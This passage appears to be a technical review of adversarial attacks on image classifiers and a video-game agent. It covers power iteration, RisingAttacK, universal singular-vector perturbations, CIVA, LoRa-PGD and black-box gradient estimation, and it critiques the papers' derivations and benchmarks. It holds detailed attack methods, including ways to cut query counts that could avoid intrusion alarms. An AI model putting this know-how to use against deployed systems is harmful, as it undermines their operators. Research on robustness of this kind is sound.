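An ℓ2 budget of ε limits the sum of the cᵢ² to ε². The outputs move furthest when the whole budget goes to v₁, the direction with the largest singular value, σ₁. The best perturbation is therefore εv₁ or −εv₁, and either one moves the outputs by εσ₁.

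Power iteration finds v₁ using only products with J and its transpose. The attacker starts from a random vector v and repeats

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖₂.

Before rescaling, each iteration multiplies the coefficient of vᵢ by σᵢ², so the direction with the largest singular value comes to dominate. With J = diag(3, 1), the vector (1, 1) becomes (9, 1), then (81, 1), then (729, 1). Convergence is slower when the top two singular values are close. If σ₂ is 95% of σ₁, reducing the v₂ component a hundredfold relative to the v₁ component takes 45 iterations. The attacker can usually stop earlier, because when the two values are this close, a mixture of v₁ and v₂ moves the outputs almost as far as v₁ alone.

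Power iteration doesn't require the attacker to store J, and it takes only two passes per iteration. A forward-mode pass carries v through the network alongside the image to compute Jv, and a backward pass then computes Jᵀ(Jv). For a 1,000-class ImageNet model, storing J would take 0.6 GB at four bytes per entry, and building it row by row would take 1,000 backward passes. For the 197 × 768 outputs of a ViT-Base layer, J would take 91 GB.

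Computing one gradient also takes a forward and a backward pass, but the forward-mode pass in each iteration does roughly twice the work of an ordinary forward pass, so an iteration takes somewhat more compute than a PGD step. Twenty iterations take at least as much compute as a 20-step PGD attack, and the direction they produce does not depend on the loss.

Suppose J = diag(3, 1) and the loss is the second output. A unit step along the top singular direction, (1, 0), moves the outputs by 3 but doesn't change the loss. The gradient is (0, 1), and a unit step along it moves the outputs by 1 and raises the loss by 1. If the loss is instead the sum of the two outputs, the gradient is (3, 1), and the top singular direction accounts for 90% of its squared length.

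In general, with q = ∇_zL for the gradient with respect to the logits,

∇ₓL = Σ σᵢ(uᵢ·q)vᵢ.

In the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the weight on each right singular vector is its singular value times the alignment of the matching left singular vector with the loss gradient at the output. The sign of v₁ is arbitrary, and in the linear approximation, if one sign raises the loss, the other lowers it. A useful attack has to account for the attacker's goal, either in the matrix it decomposes or in the coefficients it gives to the singular vectors.

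### Forcing an ordered list of wrong answers

Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) do both in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*. Their white-box attack, RisingAttacK, has an unusually demanding goal. The attacker picks K wrong classes and an order for them, such as car, tree and table for a photograph of a dog, and the attack must make the model rank these classes highest, in that order. With K = 1, this is an ordinary targeted attack.

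The goal is for the logit for car to exceed that for tree, tree to exceed table, and table to exceed every other class. To shorten this chain of inequalities, Paniagua and colleagues keep the K target logits, the 5K highest other logits and one smooth maximum of the rest. That leaves 6K + 1 values and 6K comparisons between neighbours. They compute the differences with a matrix R, whose rows have the form (1, −1, 0, …, 0). Up to a sign, the adversarial Jacobian is H = RJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the shortened list of logits. Each row of H is the pixel direction that most quickly increases one class's lead over the next.

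At each iteration, the attack linearises the model at the current image and looks for the shortest δ that satisfies

Hδ ≥ b,

where each entry of b is the required lead minus the current one. Minimising a squared length under linear constraints is a quadratic programme. Any part of δ perpendicular to the rows of H adds length without affecting a constraint, so the solution is a combination of the right singular vectors with non-zero singular values. The search shrinks from 150,528 unknowns to at most 6K, which is 180 for K = 30, and the linearised problem loses nothing.

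The attack keeps all the singular vectors, so the singular values do not select directions. The singular vectors form an orthogonal basis for the space spanned by the rows of H, which are gradients, and any linear combination of those gradients lies in the same space. The paper's title therefore describes where gradient steps can lie, and is not evidence that a few leading singular vectors would be enough.

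The printed derivation also contains a gap. After writing H = UΣVᵀ and δ = Vε (ε here is the vector of coefficients), Paniagua and colleagues replace the constraints UΣε ≥ b with Σε ≥ Uᵀb. Multiplying by Uᵀ preserves an equation but generally not an inequality, because U can have negative entries. The new constraints separate into one condition per singular vector, and the solution then depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves H unchanged, but the programme uses vᵢ under one sign and drops it under the other. The success rates remain valid as measurements on real models, but they do not validate this step.

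The attack clips the largest 0.5% of each solution's entries, which would otherwise produce a high ℓ∞ norm. It alternates between minimising the distance from the current image, which reaches the target ranking quickly, and minimising the distance from the original, which then shrinks the perturbation. It sets no limit on the perturbation's norm in advance, so the norm of successful perturbations is a result of the attack.

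### Results on ViT-B and DeiT-B

The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and five random target lists for each K. Two of the four models attacked were transformers (ViT-B and DeiT-B), and the other two were convolutional. RisingAttacK was compared only with QuadAttacK, a 2023 attack that two of the same researchers co-developed. QuadAttacK solves a similar optimisation problem for the features just before the final classification layer, then uses gradient steps to find pixels that produce those features. Each cell in the table below gives the result for QuadAttacK first and RisingAttacK second, after 60 iterations.

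| K | ViT-B success (%) | ViT-B ℓ2 norm | DeiT-B success (%) | DeiT-B ℓ2 norm | ViT-B seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98 / 93.88 | 1.57 / 0.44 | 100 / 97.94 | 1.39 / 0.33 | 2.6 / 1.3 |
| 5 | 99.80 / 57.12 | 3.64 / 1.17 | 99.84 / 99.92 | 3.40 / 1.06 | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| 10 | 91.30 / 99.36 | 4.52 / 1.99 | 97.62 / 99.96 | 4.37 / 1.51 | 4.6 / 8.3 |
| 15 | 84.04 / 99.88 | 6.27 / 2.88 | 97.50 / 100 | 6.07 / 2.20 | 4.8 / 12.0 |
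| 20 | 78.28 / 98.64 | 7.91 / 3.76 | 96.12 / 99.56 | 7.70 / 2.92 | 5.0 / 15.8 |
| 25 | 68.72 / 99.44 | 9.43 / 5.57 | 86.44 / 98.54 | 9.38 / 5.19 | 5.3 / 36.0 |
| 30 | 32.72 / 95.34 | 9.67 / 9.73 | 6.40 / 51.50 | 9.37 / 9.44 | 5.2 / 43.4 |

(The original table appears to swap the headings for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, since the ℓ1 norm can never be the smaller of the two.)

RisingAttacK's perturbations are much shorter than QuadAttacK's at most values of K, and it succeeds far more often on the longest lists. At K = 5 on ViT-B, however, it fails on 43% of attempts, while QuadAttacK almost never fails. This result still counts as a win under the paper's figure of merit, which multiplies the ratio of success rates by an average ratio of norms. The norms include only successful attempts, so an attack that fails on the hard images can appear to need smaller perturbations than it does. With 30 iterations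 and K = 20 on ViT-B, the figure of merit reaches 1,611, mainly because QuadAttacK succeeded on only 2 of 5,000 attempts.

The comparison also depends on run time, because RisingAttacK computes a Jacobian with 6K + 1 rows at every iteration, whereas an ordinary gradient needs one backward pass. On ViT-B with K = 20, 30 iterations of RisingAttacK take 8.0 seconds and succeed on 49.56% of attempts, while 60 iterations of QuadAttacK take 5.0 seconds and succeed on 78.28%. On DeiT-B, the corresponding success rates are 63.48% and 96.12%. At K = 20, then, RisingAttacK succeeds more often only when the two attacks are given equal iterations instead of equal time, although its perturbations remain shorter. At K = 30 on ViT-B, 30 iterations of RisingAttacK succeed more often than 60 of QuadAttacK (55.68% against 32.72%), but they take four times as long.

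Paniagua and colleagues attribute the slow speed to their current implementation of the Jacobian. Their results favour solving for pixels directly over solving for features first, at least when small perturbations matter more than time. The results do not show an advantage over a full-gradient attack, because they did not run PGD, even at K = 1, where a targeted version would have been a natural comparison.

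### One direction for many images

RisingAttacK has to decompose a new Jacobian at every step for every image. A universal perturbation avoids this by using a single δ for most images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such perturbations from the Jacobians of a hidden layer. Using only 64 images, they built perturbations that changed the predicted label of more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images (the fooling rate). Their work predates vision transformers, so they did not test the method on them.

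If J_ℓ(x) is the Jacobian of the chosen layer at image x, the method maximises

Σₓ ‖J_ℓ(x)δ‖_q^q, subject to ‖δ‖_p = 1,

over a small batch of images. When p and q are both 2, the solution is the top right singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another. For other norms, the solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector. Choosing p = ∞ fits the method to an ℓ∞ budget, and power iteration then ends each update with the same sign function as PGD.

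For p = ∞ and q = 2, the attacker computes J_ℓ(x)δ for every image, multiplies each result by that image's transposed Jacobian, adds the products and takes the sign of each entry in the sum. One update over 64 images takes 64 forward-mode and 64 backward passes, which only need to run between the pixels and the chosen layer. Once δ is computed, attacking a new image only requires adding δ to it.

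The objective uses no labels or classification loss. It relies on a disturbance in the hidden layer growing as it passes through the rest of the network, and the diag(3, 1) example shows why this can fail. Only the fooling rate shows whether the large feature change also changes the prediction.

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, extended the method to perturbations that change few pixels and included transformers among the models they attacked. After each multiplication by the transposed Jacobians, their version of power iteration keeps only the largest entries and sets the others to zero. It lowers the number kept gradually to the target, because cutting too many entries at the start could trap the search in a poor solution. They fitted each perturbation on 256 ImageNet images and allowed it to alter 5% of the pixels.

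| Victim | Architecture | Sparse perturbation: fooling rate (%) | Dense singular vector: fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 52.50 | 26.01 |
| DeiT-Base | Transformer | 43.37 | 31.10 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 94.84 | 35.93 |
| DenseNet-161 | Convolutional | 89.11 | 34.25 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | Convolutional | 15.22 | 13.49 |

In the 2025 journal version, Kuvshinova and colleagues describe the fooling rate of over 50% as an average across models, and only one of the two transformers exceeds 50%. Counting only images the model had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 46.76% for ViT-Base and 36.12% for DeiT-Base. It succeeded less often on both transformers than on most of the seven convolutional models, but even less often on the two EfficientNets.

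The sparse and dense columns use very different perturbation budgets. The sparse attack could change its chosen pixels across the full range of values, while the dense attack could change each value by at most 10/255. Before clipping to valid colours, changing 2,509 values by the full range gives an ℓ2 norm of about 50, compared with about 15 for changing all 150,528 values by 10/255. The sparse attack is therefore effective within its budget, but the table does not show that sparsity gives better directions.

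On ViT-Base, the altered pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between the model's image patches, and the attack worked best when it targeted the first encoder layer. Since the same matrix E embeds every patch, a pattern that repeats from patch to patch changes all the tokens in a similar way, which may be why the search produced one. When Kuvshinova and colleagues made the attack change 4 by 4 blocks instead of scattered single pixels, still covering 5% of the image, the fooling rate fell from 52.50% to 15.44% on ViT-Base but rose from 89.85% to 94.57% on ResNet-101.

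Fitting requires few images but a lot of computation. Each model needed its own layer, q and block size, and the full search over nine models took 765 GPU hours.

### Reusing attack directions from frame to frame

A universal perturbation is the same for every image. An attacker can partly adapt to each input by collecting many perturbations, finding the few directions they share, and choosing new coefficients for those directions each time. Black-box attackers use the same idea when they learn subspaces from surrogate models. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a white-box setting to an agent that acts on a stream of video frames.

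Wang and colleagues attacked DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that updates an internal state with every frame and uses it to choose actions. DreamerV3 is recurrent and contains no transformer. They mention transformer-based agents of this type as a separate line of work but did not attack one. Their results are evidence about the method, but its strength against transformers is unknown.

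The input is a 64 by 64 colour image, so δ has 12,288 entries. The attack works against the agent's critic, the part that predicts future reward:

1. Run the agent normally for 200 frames, then compute a PGD perturbation for each of 600 frames. Each takes eight gradient steps that lower the critic's prediction, within an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255.
2. Stack the 600 perturbations as the rows of a matrix and apply SVD. Keep the top r = 32 right singular vectors as the columns of a matrix V_r.
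3. During the attack, write each frame's perturbation as δ = V_rα and take gradient steps on the 32 coefficients in α. Blend the result with the previous frame's coefficients, giving the old ones a weight of 0.75, so that the pattern does not flicker.

The SVD here is taken of finished perturbations, so a large singular value means that PGD used the corresponding direction heavily across the 600 frames. These directions already depend on the loss, which avoids the problem in the diag(3, 1) example.

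Wang and colleagues argue that the matrix should have low rank because the critic's output depends on the pixels only through a much smaller internal state. This argument, like the rank limit on J, applies to one frame at a time. For the overlap between frames, they report that the top 32 directions hold over 95% of the energy on every task. They also say that reaching 95% takes between 28 and 40 directions, depending on the task, which contradicts the first claim if any task needs more than 32. The energy figure is computed on the 600 perturbations used for the SVD, so it does not measure how much of the gradient V_r captures on new frames.

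CIVA was the strongest of six attacks on two tasks and tied for first on the third. On a simulated walking task, it lowered the agent's reward from 952.25 to 703.97, a drop of 26.07%. A fixed universal perturbation lowered it by 23.25%, so most of the effect did not require adjusting the perturbation to each frame. On the video game Pong, CIVA lowered the score from 21 to 3, while the universal perturbation lowered it only to 18. On Crafter, a survival game, both caused a drop of 29.70%. Each result is an average over five episodes, reported without a measure of spread. All seven Pong averages are whole numbers, which is unlikely if the five episodes differed much, so the sample may be less informative than its size suggests.

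On the walking task, Wang and colleagues also changed parts of the attack:

| Directions available | Smoothing between frames | Drop in reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 32 from the critic's perturbations | Yes | 26.07 |
| Top 32 from the critic's perturbations | No | 26.84 |
| All 12,288, using per-frame PGD | No | 12.61 |
| 32 random directions | Yes | 6.90 |
| Top 32 from the reward predictor's perturbations | Yes | 4.84 |

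The fairest comparison with per-frame PGD is the version without smoothing, 26.84% against 12.61%. Using fewer directions more than doubles the damage, which is surprising because the best perturbation in a subspace can't lower the critic's prediction on a frame more than the best perturbation overall. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the recurrent state, which averages out isolated disturbances but accumulates consistent ones.

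Another possible cause is that CIVA starts each frame's search from the previous coefficients, so its eight steps per frame accumulate across frames. The full-pixel variant is not described as doing this. The subspace perturbations also changed the image more visibly, with a structural similarity to the original of 0.675, against 0.908 for full-pixel PGD (1 means identical). The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the choice of directions.

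It is also unclear whether CIVA saves computation. At every step, it calculates the full pixel gradient and then multiplies it by the transpose of V_r to get 32 numbers, so it needs the same forward and backward passes as full-pixel PGD, plus a small multiplication. Wang and colleagues report that it runs about ten times faster per frame and credit the smaller number of variables, but having fewer variables does not shorten the backward pass. If the speed-up is real, it must come mainly from something else in the implementation.

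Their theoretical bound on the attack strength lost by restricting perturbations to the subspace has a similar weakness. Under this bound, the loss grows only with the square of the distance between the best full-pixel perturbation and the subspace. They assume that the gradient vanishes for pixels that have reached the ℓ∞ limit. At an optimum, however, it vanishes for the pixels that have not reached the limit and can be large for the others, so the loss can grow in proportion to the distance itself.

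Wang and colleagues chose r = 32 using the 95% energy rule. They state that more directions bring almost no improvement and that fewer weaken the attack, but they report no rewards at any other rank. They also contrast their subspace with two common alternatives, the principal components of the observed frames (PCA) and the smooth wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), but test neither. The random basis is a much weaker alternative. In 12,288 dimensions, 32 random directions capture on average 0.26% of the gradient's energy, which gives about 5% of the full gain under the √ρ rule for an ℓ2 budget.

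## Low-rank projected gradient descent

Unlike CIVA, which searches a fixed set of 32 directions, Savostianova and colleagues' LoRa-PGD restricts only the matrix rank of the perturbation in each colour channel. It finds the perturbation by gradient steps, and the result can still change every pixel. How much the rank limit weakens the attack depends on the norm that defines the budget and on how quickly the singular values of the gradient fall, with each channel of the gradient treated as a matrix.

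### A perturbation made of two thin factors

For an image with N rows and M columns, LoRa-PGD writes each channel of the perturbation as

δ_c = U_cV_c,

where U_c has N rows and r columns, and V_c has r rows and M columns. The rank of the product cannot exceed r. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Multiply the factors, rescale the product to ℓ2 length ε, add it to the image and clip the result to valid colours.
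2. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to U and V at that image.
3. Divide each gradient by its length and add it to its factor.

If G_c is the pixel gradient for one channel, the gradients for the factors U_c and V_c, ignoring the rescaling, are G_cV_cᵀ and U_cᵀG_c. Computing them takes one ordinary backward pass and two small matrix multiplications per channel. The rescaling sets the perturbation to its full allowed size at every step. Clipping can raise the rank again, because the clipped pixels no longer match the product U_cV_c.

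Savostianova and colleagues tried three starting points. The random start fills one factor with Gaussian noise and the other with zeros, as in LoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models with low-rank updates. The factors' product is zero, so the attack begins at the original image, and the first gradient step changes only the zero factor. The transfer start computes a fast gradient sign perturbation on a standard model and truncates it to rank r with SVD. The warm-up start does the same on the model under attack.

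The factors hold r(N + M) numbers per channel, against NM for the full perturbation. At 224 by 224 pixels, the saving disappears at r = 112, half the full rank. On CIFAR-10, Savostianova and colleagues report 12,002 KB for a stored batch of PGD perturbations, 2,254 KB at 10% of full rank, 7,504 KB at 30% and 12,002 KB at 50%. (They give the batch size as 5,000 images, but the figures fit 1,000 images at four bytes per number.)

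These savings apply to storing the perturbation, but running the attack still requires the full pixel gradient and the network's intermediate values. In ViT-Base, the tokens at a single layer hold 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers, slightly more than the whole perturbation. Backpropagation needs arrays of that size from all 12 layers, so compressing δ would barely reduce peak memory.

### What the singular values of attacked images show

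Savostianova and colleagues got the idea for LoRa-PGD by measuring how PGD changes an image's singular values. They ran PGD on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, treated each colour channel as a matrix, and found that the relative changes were concentrated among the small singular values. The standard models they attacked, WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50, were convolutional.

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that about 70% of the changes were near zero for a vision transformer and two convolutional networks. The share was about 80% for a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. The changes also clustered more tightly around zero for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 than for the ordinary models. Both groups concluded that the perturbations themselves have approximately low rank.

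The rank of a perturbation cannot be inferred from how many of the image's singular values it changes. If the image is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, multiplying it by a rotation matrix of 0.1 radians leaves both singular values at 1. Yet the perturbation, which is the rotation matrix minus the identity, has two singular values of about 0.1 and therefore full rank. Conversely, adding 0.3 to every entry of diag(2, 1) is a rank-one perturbation, but it changes both singular values, from 2 and 1 to about 2.38 and 1.22.

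The measurement fails because it misses most of the perturbation. If the image has distinct, non-zero singular values and singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, a small δ changes the i-th singular value by about uᵢᵀδvᵢ. In the basis given by these singular vectors, a channel of δ has 224 × 224 coordinates, but to first order only the 224 on the diagonal affect the singular values. A random perturbation has on average 0.4% of its squared length on the diagonal, so most singular values would hardly change even if the noise had full rank.

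The changes are concentrated among the small singular values for a similarly ordinary reason. No singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of δ, which is at most the ℓ2 length of δ. A uniform grey channel with pixel values of 0.5 has a top singular value of 112, so a perturbation of length 0.25 can change it by at most about 0.2%. The same perturbation could change a singular value of 0.5 by half.

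The part of the perturbation that the measurement misses may also be more harmful than the rest. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares noise that alters only an image's singular values with perturbations of equal energy that introduce new singular directions. The new directions disrupted the images' low-rank structure more and were amplified more.

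A better test is to decompose the perturbation itself and compare it with an unstructured baseline. *SRAP* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against face-swapping software, compares the singular values of a PGD perturbation with those of the same perturbation after its pixels are shuffled. It also compares attacks from different random starts. The attacks' leading singular subspaces agreed most, relative to a baseline, at a dimension of about 45. The researchers chose a rank of 50 based on task performance, because singular values above a noise threshold do not prove that the perturbation is a low-rank signal plus noise.

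### How the norm sets the best rank

Let G be the gradient for one channel, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . To first order, δ raises the loss by the sum of the products of matching entries of G and δ. Von Neumann's trace inequality limits this gain to

Σ σᵢ(G)σᵢ(δ),

and δ reaches the limit when it uses the singular vectors of G in the same order. The attacker only has to decide how to divide the budget among the singular values of δ.

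An ℓ2 budget, which for a matrix is also called a Frobenius budget, limits the sum of their squares to ε². If at most r of them can be non-zero, the largest possible gain is

ε√(σ₁² + … + σ_r²).

When the perturbation δ is limited to rank r and Frobenius norm ε, the attacker maximizes the first-order increase in loss by truncating the gradient G to rank r and rescaling the result to norm ε. A nuclear-norm limit instead caps the sum of the singular values of δ at ε. Each unit of nuclear norm adds at most σ₁, the largest singular value of G, to the first-order increase, so the best perturbation is the rank-one matrix εu₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding singular vectors. The resulting increase is εσ₁, however slowly the remaining singular values of G fall.

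Suppose the gradient G has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, a step along the full gradient increases the loss by √22·ε, or about 4.69ε, to first order. The best rank-one step increases it by 4ε, which is 85% of that, and the best rank-two step by 4.47ε, or 95%. Under a nuclear-norm budget of ε, the best rank-one step still increases the loss by 4ε, but a step along the full gradient increases it by only 2.75ε.

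Truncating a gradient to low rank can preserve most of the ℓ2 gain even when the gradient has no structure. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the top 10% of singular values hold about 31% of the squared length, the top 20% hold 54%, and the top half hold 89%. Truncation at these ranks would therefore keep about 56%, 73% and 95% of the ℓ2 gain, so a half-rank attack that nearly matches PGD is not evidence of low-rank structure.

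Liu and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, on 1,000 images, then rebuilt each perturbation from its top 20% of singular values. The median ℓ2 norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation alone can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably lengthened the truncated versions until they worked again, though they do not describe this step or name the victim model. If so, by the linear rule, the top fifth of the spectrum holds about 87% of the squared length (2.27²/2.44²), well above the 54% expected from noise. This is better evidence of low rank than the singular values of the attacked images.

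The nuclear norm treats singular values as the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute entries, treats pixels. Under an ℓ1 budget, the best linear step puts everything on the pixel value with the largest gradient, as Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) set out in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*. That is the best use of a small ℓ1 budget, but it can still be a weak attack. On a vision transformer classifying CIFAR-10, five such steps with a budget of 64/255 changed an average of 1.91 values per image and lowered accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%. (The ten-step results repeat those for a convolutional network to the last digit, probably a copying error.)

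### Why sign steps resist truncation

The sign step of ℓ∞ PGD can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step. For example, a gradient whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + 0.5 has rank two at any size. Its sign matrix has +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it. For a 224 by 224 channel, this sign matrix has full rank, 224.

Truncating a sign matrix, whose entries are all +ε or −ε, also makes some entries too large and others too small. The attacker then has to clip the large ones, which can raise the rank again, or shrink the whole perturbation, which wastes part of the budget. For the gradient with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best rank-one perturbation keeps 71% of the full gain under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget it keeps only 50%, gaining 2ε where the full sign step gains 4ε.

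The penalty depends on the gradient G. If G has rank one, so does its sign matrix, and the penalty is zero. Savostianova and colleagues tested only ℓ2 and nuclear-norm budgets, so their results do not extend to the ℓ∞ setting used in most of the attention attacks.

### Strength at equal length and equal nuclear norm

LoRa-PGD and PGD each took ten steps on 5,000 images per dataset, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted class did not change, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The first two LoRa-PGD columns use the warm-up start. In the last column, LoRa-PGD matches the nuclear norm of PGD's perturbation instead of its ℓ2 length. The robust models come from the public RobustBench collection.

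| Victim | LoRa-PGD, 10% rank | LoRa-PGD, 50% rank | PGD | LoRa-PGD, 10% rank, equal nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard WideResNet-28-10 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Wang2023) | 88.3 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Rice2020) | 74.7 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, robust (Wong2020) | 34.7 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
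| ImageNet, robust (Salman2020) | 44.0 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, robust (Liu2023) | 69.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 56.8 |

At equal ℓ2 length, PGD is stronger than LoRa-PGD on all eight robust models tested, at every rank and with every starting point. At 10% of full rank, LoRa-PGD still changes between 78% and 95% as many predictions on those models as PGD does. LoRa-PGD beats PGD only on the standard CIFAR-10 model, where its lead at half rank is 40 images out of 5,000.

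At equal nuclear norm, LoRa-PGD outperforms PGD in every test. Savostianova and colleagues attribute this to targeting the more sensitive parts of the spectrum, but LoRa-PGD's perturbation can also be longer under this comparison. In the example with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, a full-gradient perturbation of length ε has a nuclear norm of 1.71ε. A rank-one perturbation with that nuclear norm is 71% longer and gains 45% more, whereas at equal length it would gain 15% less. On CIFAR-10, 10% of full rank is rank 3. If PGD's perturbation had the spectrum of random noise, a rank-3 perturbation with the same nuclear norm would be at least 2.8 times as long. PGD also ran under an ℓ2 budget, so it was not optimized to keep its nuclear norm low.

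An attack designed for the nuclear norm would be a fairer comparison. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already used a nuclear-norm budget, as had Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021) in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*. At each step, their attack computes the top singular pair of the gradient, forms the best rank-one perturbation and blends it into the current one. After t steps, the perturbation has rank at most t in each channel, even though the attack sets no explicit limit on rank.

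Kazemi and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks. On an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, their attack with a nuclear-norm radius of 1 reduced accuracy to 38.3% with an average ℓ2 perturbation length of 1.45. PGD reduced accuracy to 42.07% at a length of 2.97 and to 34.52% at 5.90. The low-rank attack achieved similar damage with a much shorter perturbation. But PGD had an ℓ∞ budget here and spread its changes over all pixels, so these figures do not show that the low-rank attack would beat PGD designed for ℓ2.

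None of the victim models in the LoRa-PGD tests is identified as a transformer, and the architecture of the Liu2023 model is not stated. A vision transformer's patch structure could favour low-rank perturbations if the same pattern repeats in every patch. With 16 by 16 patches, such a perturbation has at most 16 distinct rows, so its matrix rank is at most 16 out of a possible 224. The nearly regular grid that Kuvshinova and colleagues found on ViT-Base has some of this structure, but their perturbation was universal, and gradients for individual images can vary freely from patch to patch.

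### Time and the value of searching at low rank

LoRa-PGD saves no time over PGD. On an A100 GPU, LoRa-PGD at 10% rank took 728 milliseconds to attack a ResNet-50 with a batch of 100 ImageNet images, while PGD took 717. On CIFAR-10, LoRa-PGD took 287 milliseconds and PGD took 275. LoRa-PGD is much faster than the simplest alternative, which runs PGD and then truncates the result by SVD. This alternative took 3,167 milliseconds on ImageNet, because the SVD alone added about 2,400.

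The truncated PGD perturbations were nevertheless about as strong as LoRa-PGD's. Searching among low-rank perturbations from the start therefore finds no better directions than running a full-gradient attack and compressing the result, and its advantage is avoiding the SVD. The reported times are probably for the random start, since the other two starts each require an SVD. The warm-up start lowers accuracy further, for example to 34.7% rather than 35.5% on Wong2020 at 10% rank, but its running time may be closer to that of truncated PGD.

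### Low-rank attacks in adversarial training

Savostianova and colleagues present LoRa-PGD as useful for adversarial training, but their 2024 paper leaves testing this to future work. Savostianova (2025) claims in a doctoral thesis, *Low-rank structures for robustness in Deep Learning*, that adversarial training with the attack improves robustness. The university's repository has the abstract but not the full text. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and lists VGG16 and ResNet, both convolutional, as the architectures used.

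Liu and colleagues also argue for low-rank adversarial training because it would save memory. For B images of m by n pixels with c channels, they estimate that storing the perturbations takes 3Bmnc numbers at full rank and 3B(m + n)rc at rank r. They did not test this, and the argument has two gaps. The factor of three assumes an optimiser such as Adam, which stores two running averages for each variable, but ordinary PGD stores neither. They also base the low-rank factors on the rank of the Jacobian, not the rank of the perturbation.

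Precomputing compressed perturbations would save more memory, but they would gradually lose their effect as adversarial training changes the model's weights. Testing would also have to include full-gradient attacks, because a model that resists perturbations of rank 22 may still fail against those of rank 224.

### A later test on video

Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, used LoRa-PGD as a baseline. They looked for one perturbation per video that would make Mask R-CNN, a convolutional detector, miss the objects in every frame. On PETS2009, a set of surveillance videos, the attack left 94% of the original number of boxes at 10% of full rank, 67% at half rank and 63% at full rank. On traffic-camera footage, the figures were 48%, 41% and 34%.

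Savostianova and colleagues found the opposite ordering under a nuclear-norm budget. Some of the difference is probably because the attacks used that budget unequally. The limit was 60 for all ranks, but the average nuclear norm on PETS2009 was only 39.6 at 10% rank, compared with 60.9 at half rank and 60.3 at full rank. The results also varied widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 68 percentage points for the 10% version.

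Jacob and colleagues' own attack, AO-Exp, penalises the nuclear norm instead of fixing the rank. On both PETS2009 and the traffic footage, it removed more boxes than a version that keeps only the top singular value in each update. AO-Exp left 6% of the boxes on PETS2009 and 19% on the traffic footage, with average nuclear norms of 41.3 and 37.9. The fixed-rank version left 45% and 42%, with nuclear norms of 17.7 and 14.3.

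## Searching a learned subspace when gradients are hidden

LoRa-PGD computes the full pixel gradient at every step, which an attacker who can only submit images and read the model's answers cannot do. This black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from those answers, and every measurement uses a query. Commercial services charge for queries, and Liu and colleagues point out that a burst of them may also trigger an intrusion alarm. A good subspace reduces the number of queries needed by concentrating the measurements along directions where the gradient is likely to lie.

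### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attacker sees the model's confidence scores and can compute the loss L from them. To measure the slope along a unit vector u, called a probe, the attacker submits x and x + hu for some small h and calculates

(L(x + hu) − L(x)) / h ≈ g·u.

*Prior Convictions* (2018) describes the most direct use of this formula, which is to change one pixel value at a time and recover every entry of g. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a single gradient takes 150,529 queries, one for each pixel value and one for the unchanged image, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

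Most attackers settle for a rough estimate from N random probes:

ĝ = Σ (g·uᵢ)uᵢ.

The sum weights each probe by the slope along it. If the probes are perpendicular to one another, ĝ is the projection of g onto the subspace they span. The length of ĝ hardly matters, because attacks usually normalise the gradient before taking a step, as *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) notes. The useful measure is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. If the loss is locally linear, an ℓ2 step along ĝ achieves that fraction of the gain from an equally long step along g.

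### Estimating a gradient from labels

A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Far from the boundary between two classes, small probes all return the same label and reveal nothing. At the boundary, the labels split. Let s be the wrong class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and let g now be the gradient of s. Since s = 0 at the boundary, the label of x + hu reveals whether g·u is positive or negative, and the estimate becomes

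ĝ = Σ sign(g·uᵢ)uᵢ.

HopSkipJump, a widely used decision-based attack, starts from an image that already has the wrong label. It then repeats three steps, which *BlackboxBench* (2023) and *QEBA* describe:

1. Estimate the gradient at the boundary from the labels of random probes.
2. Move along the estimate, further into the wrong class's region.
3. Use binary search to return to the boundary along the line towards the original image.

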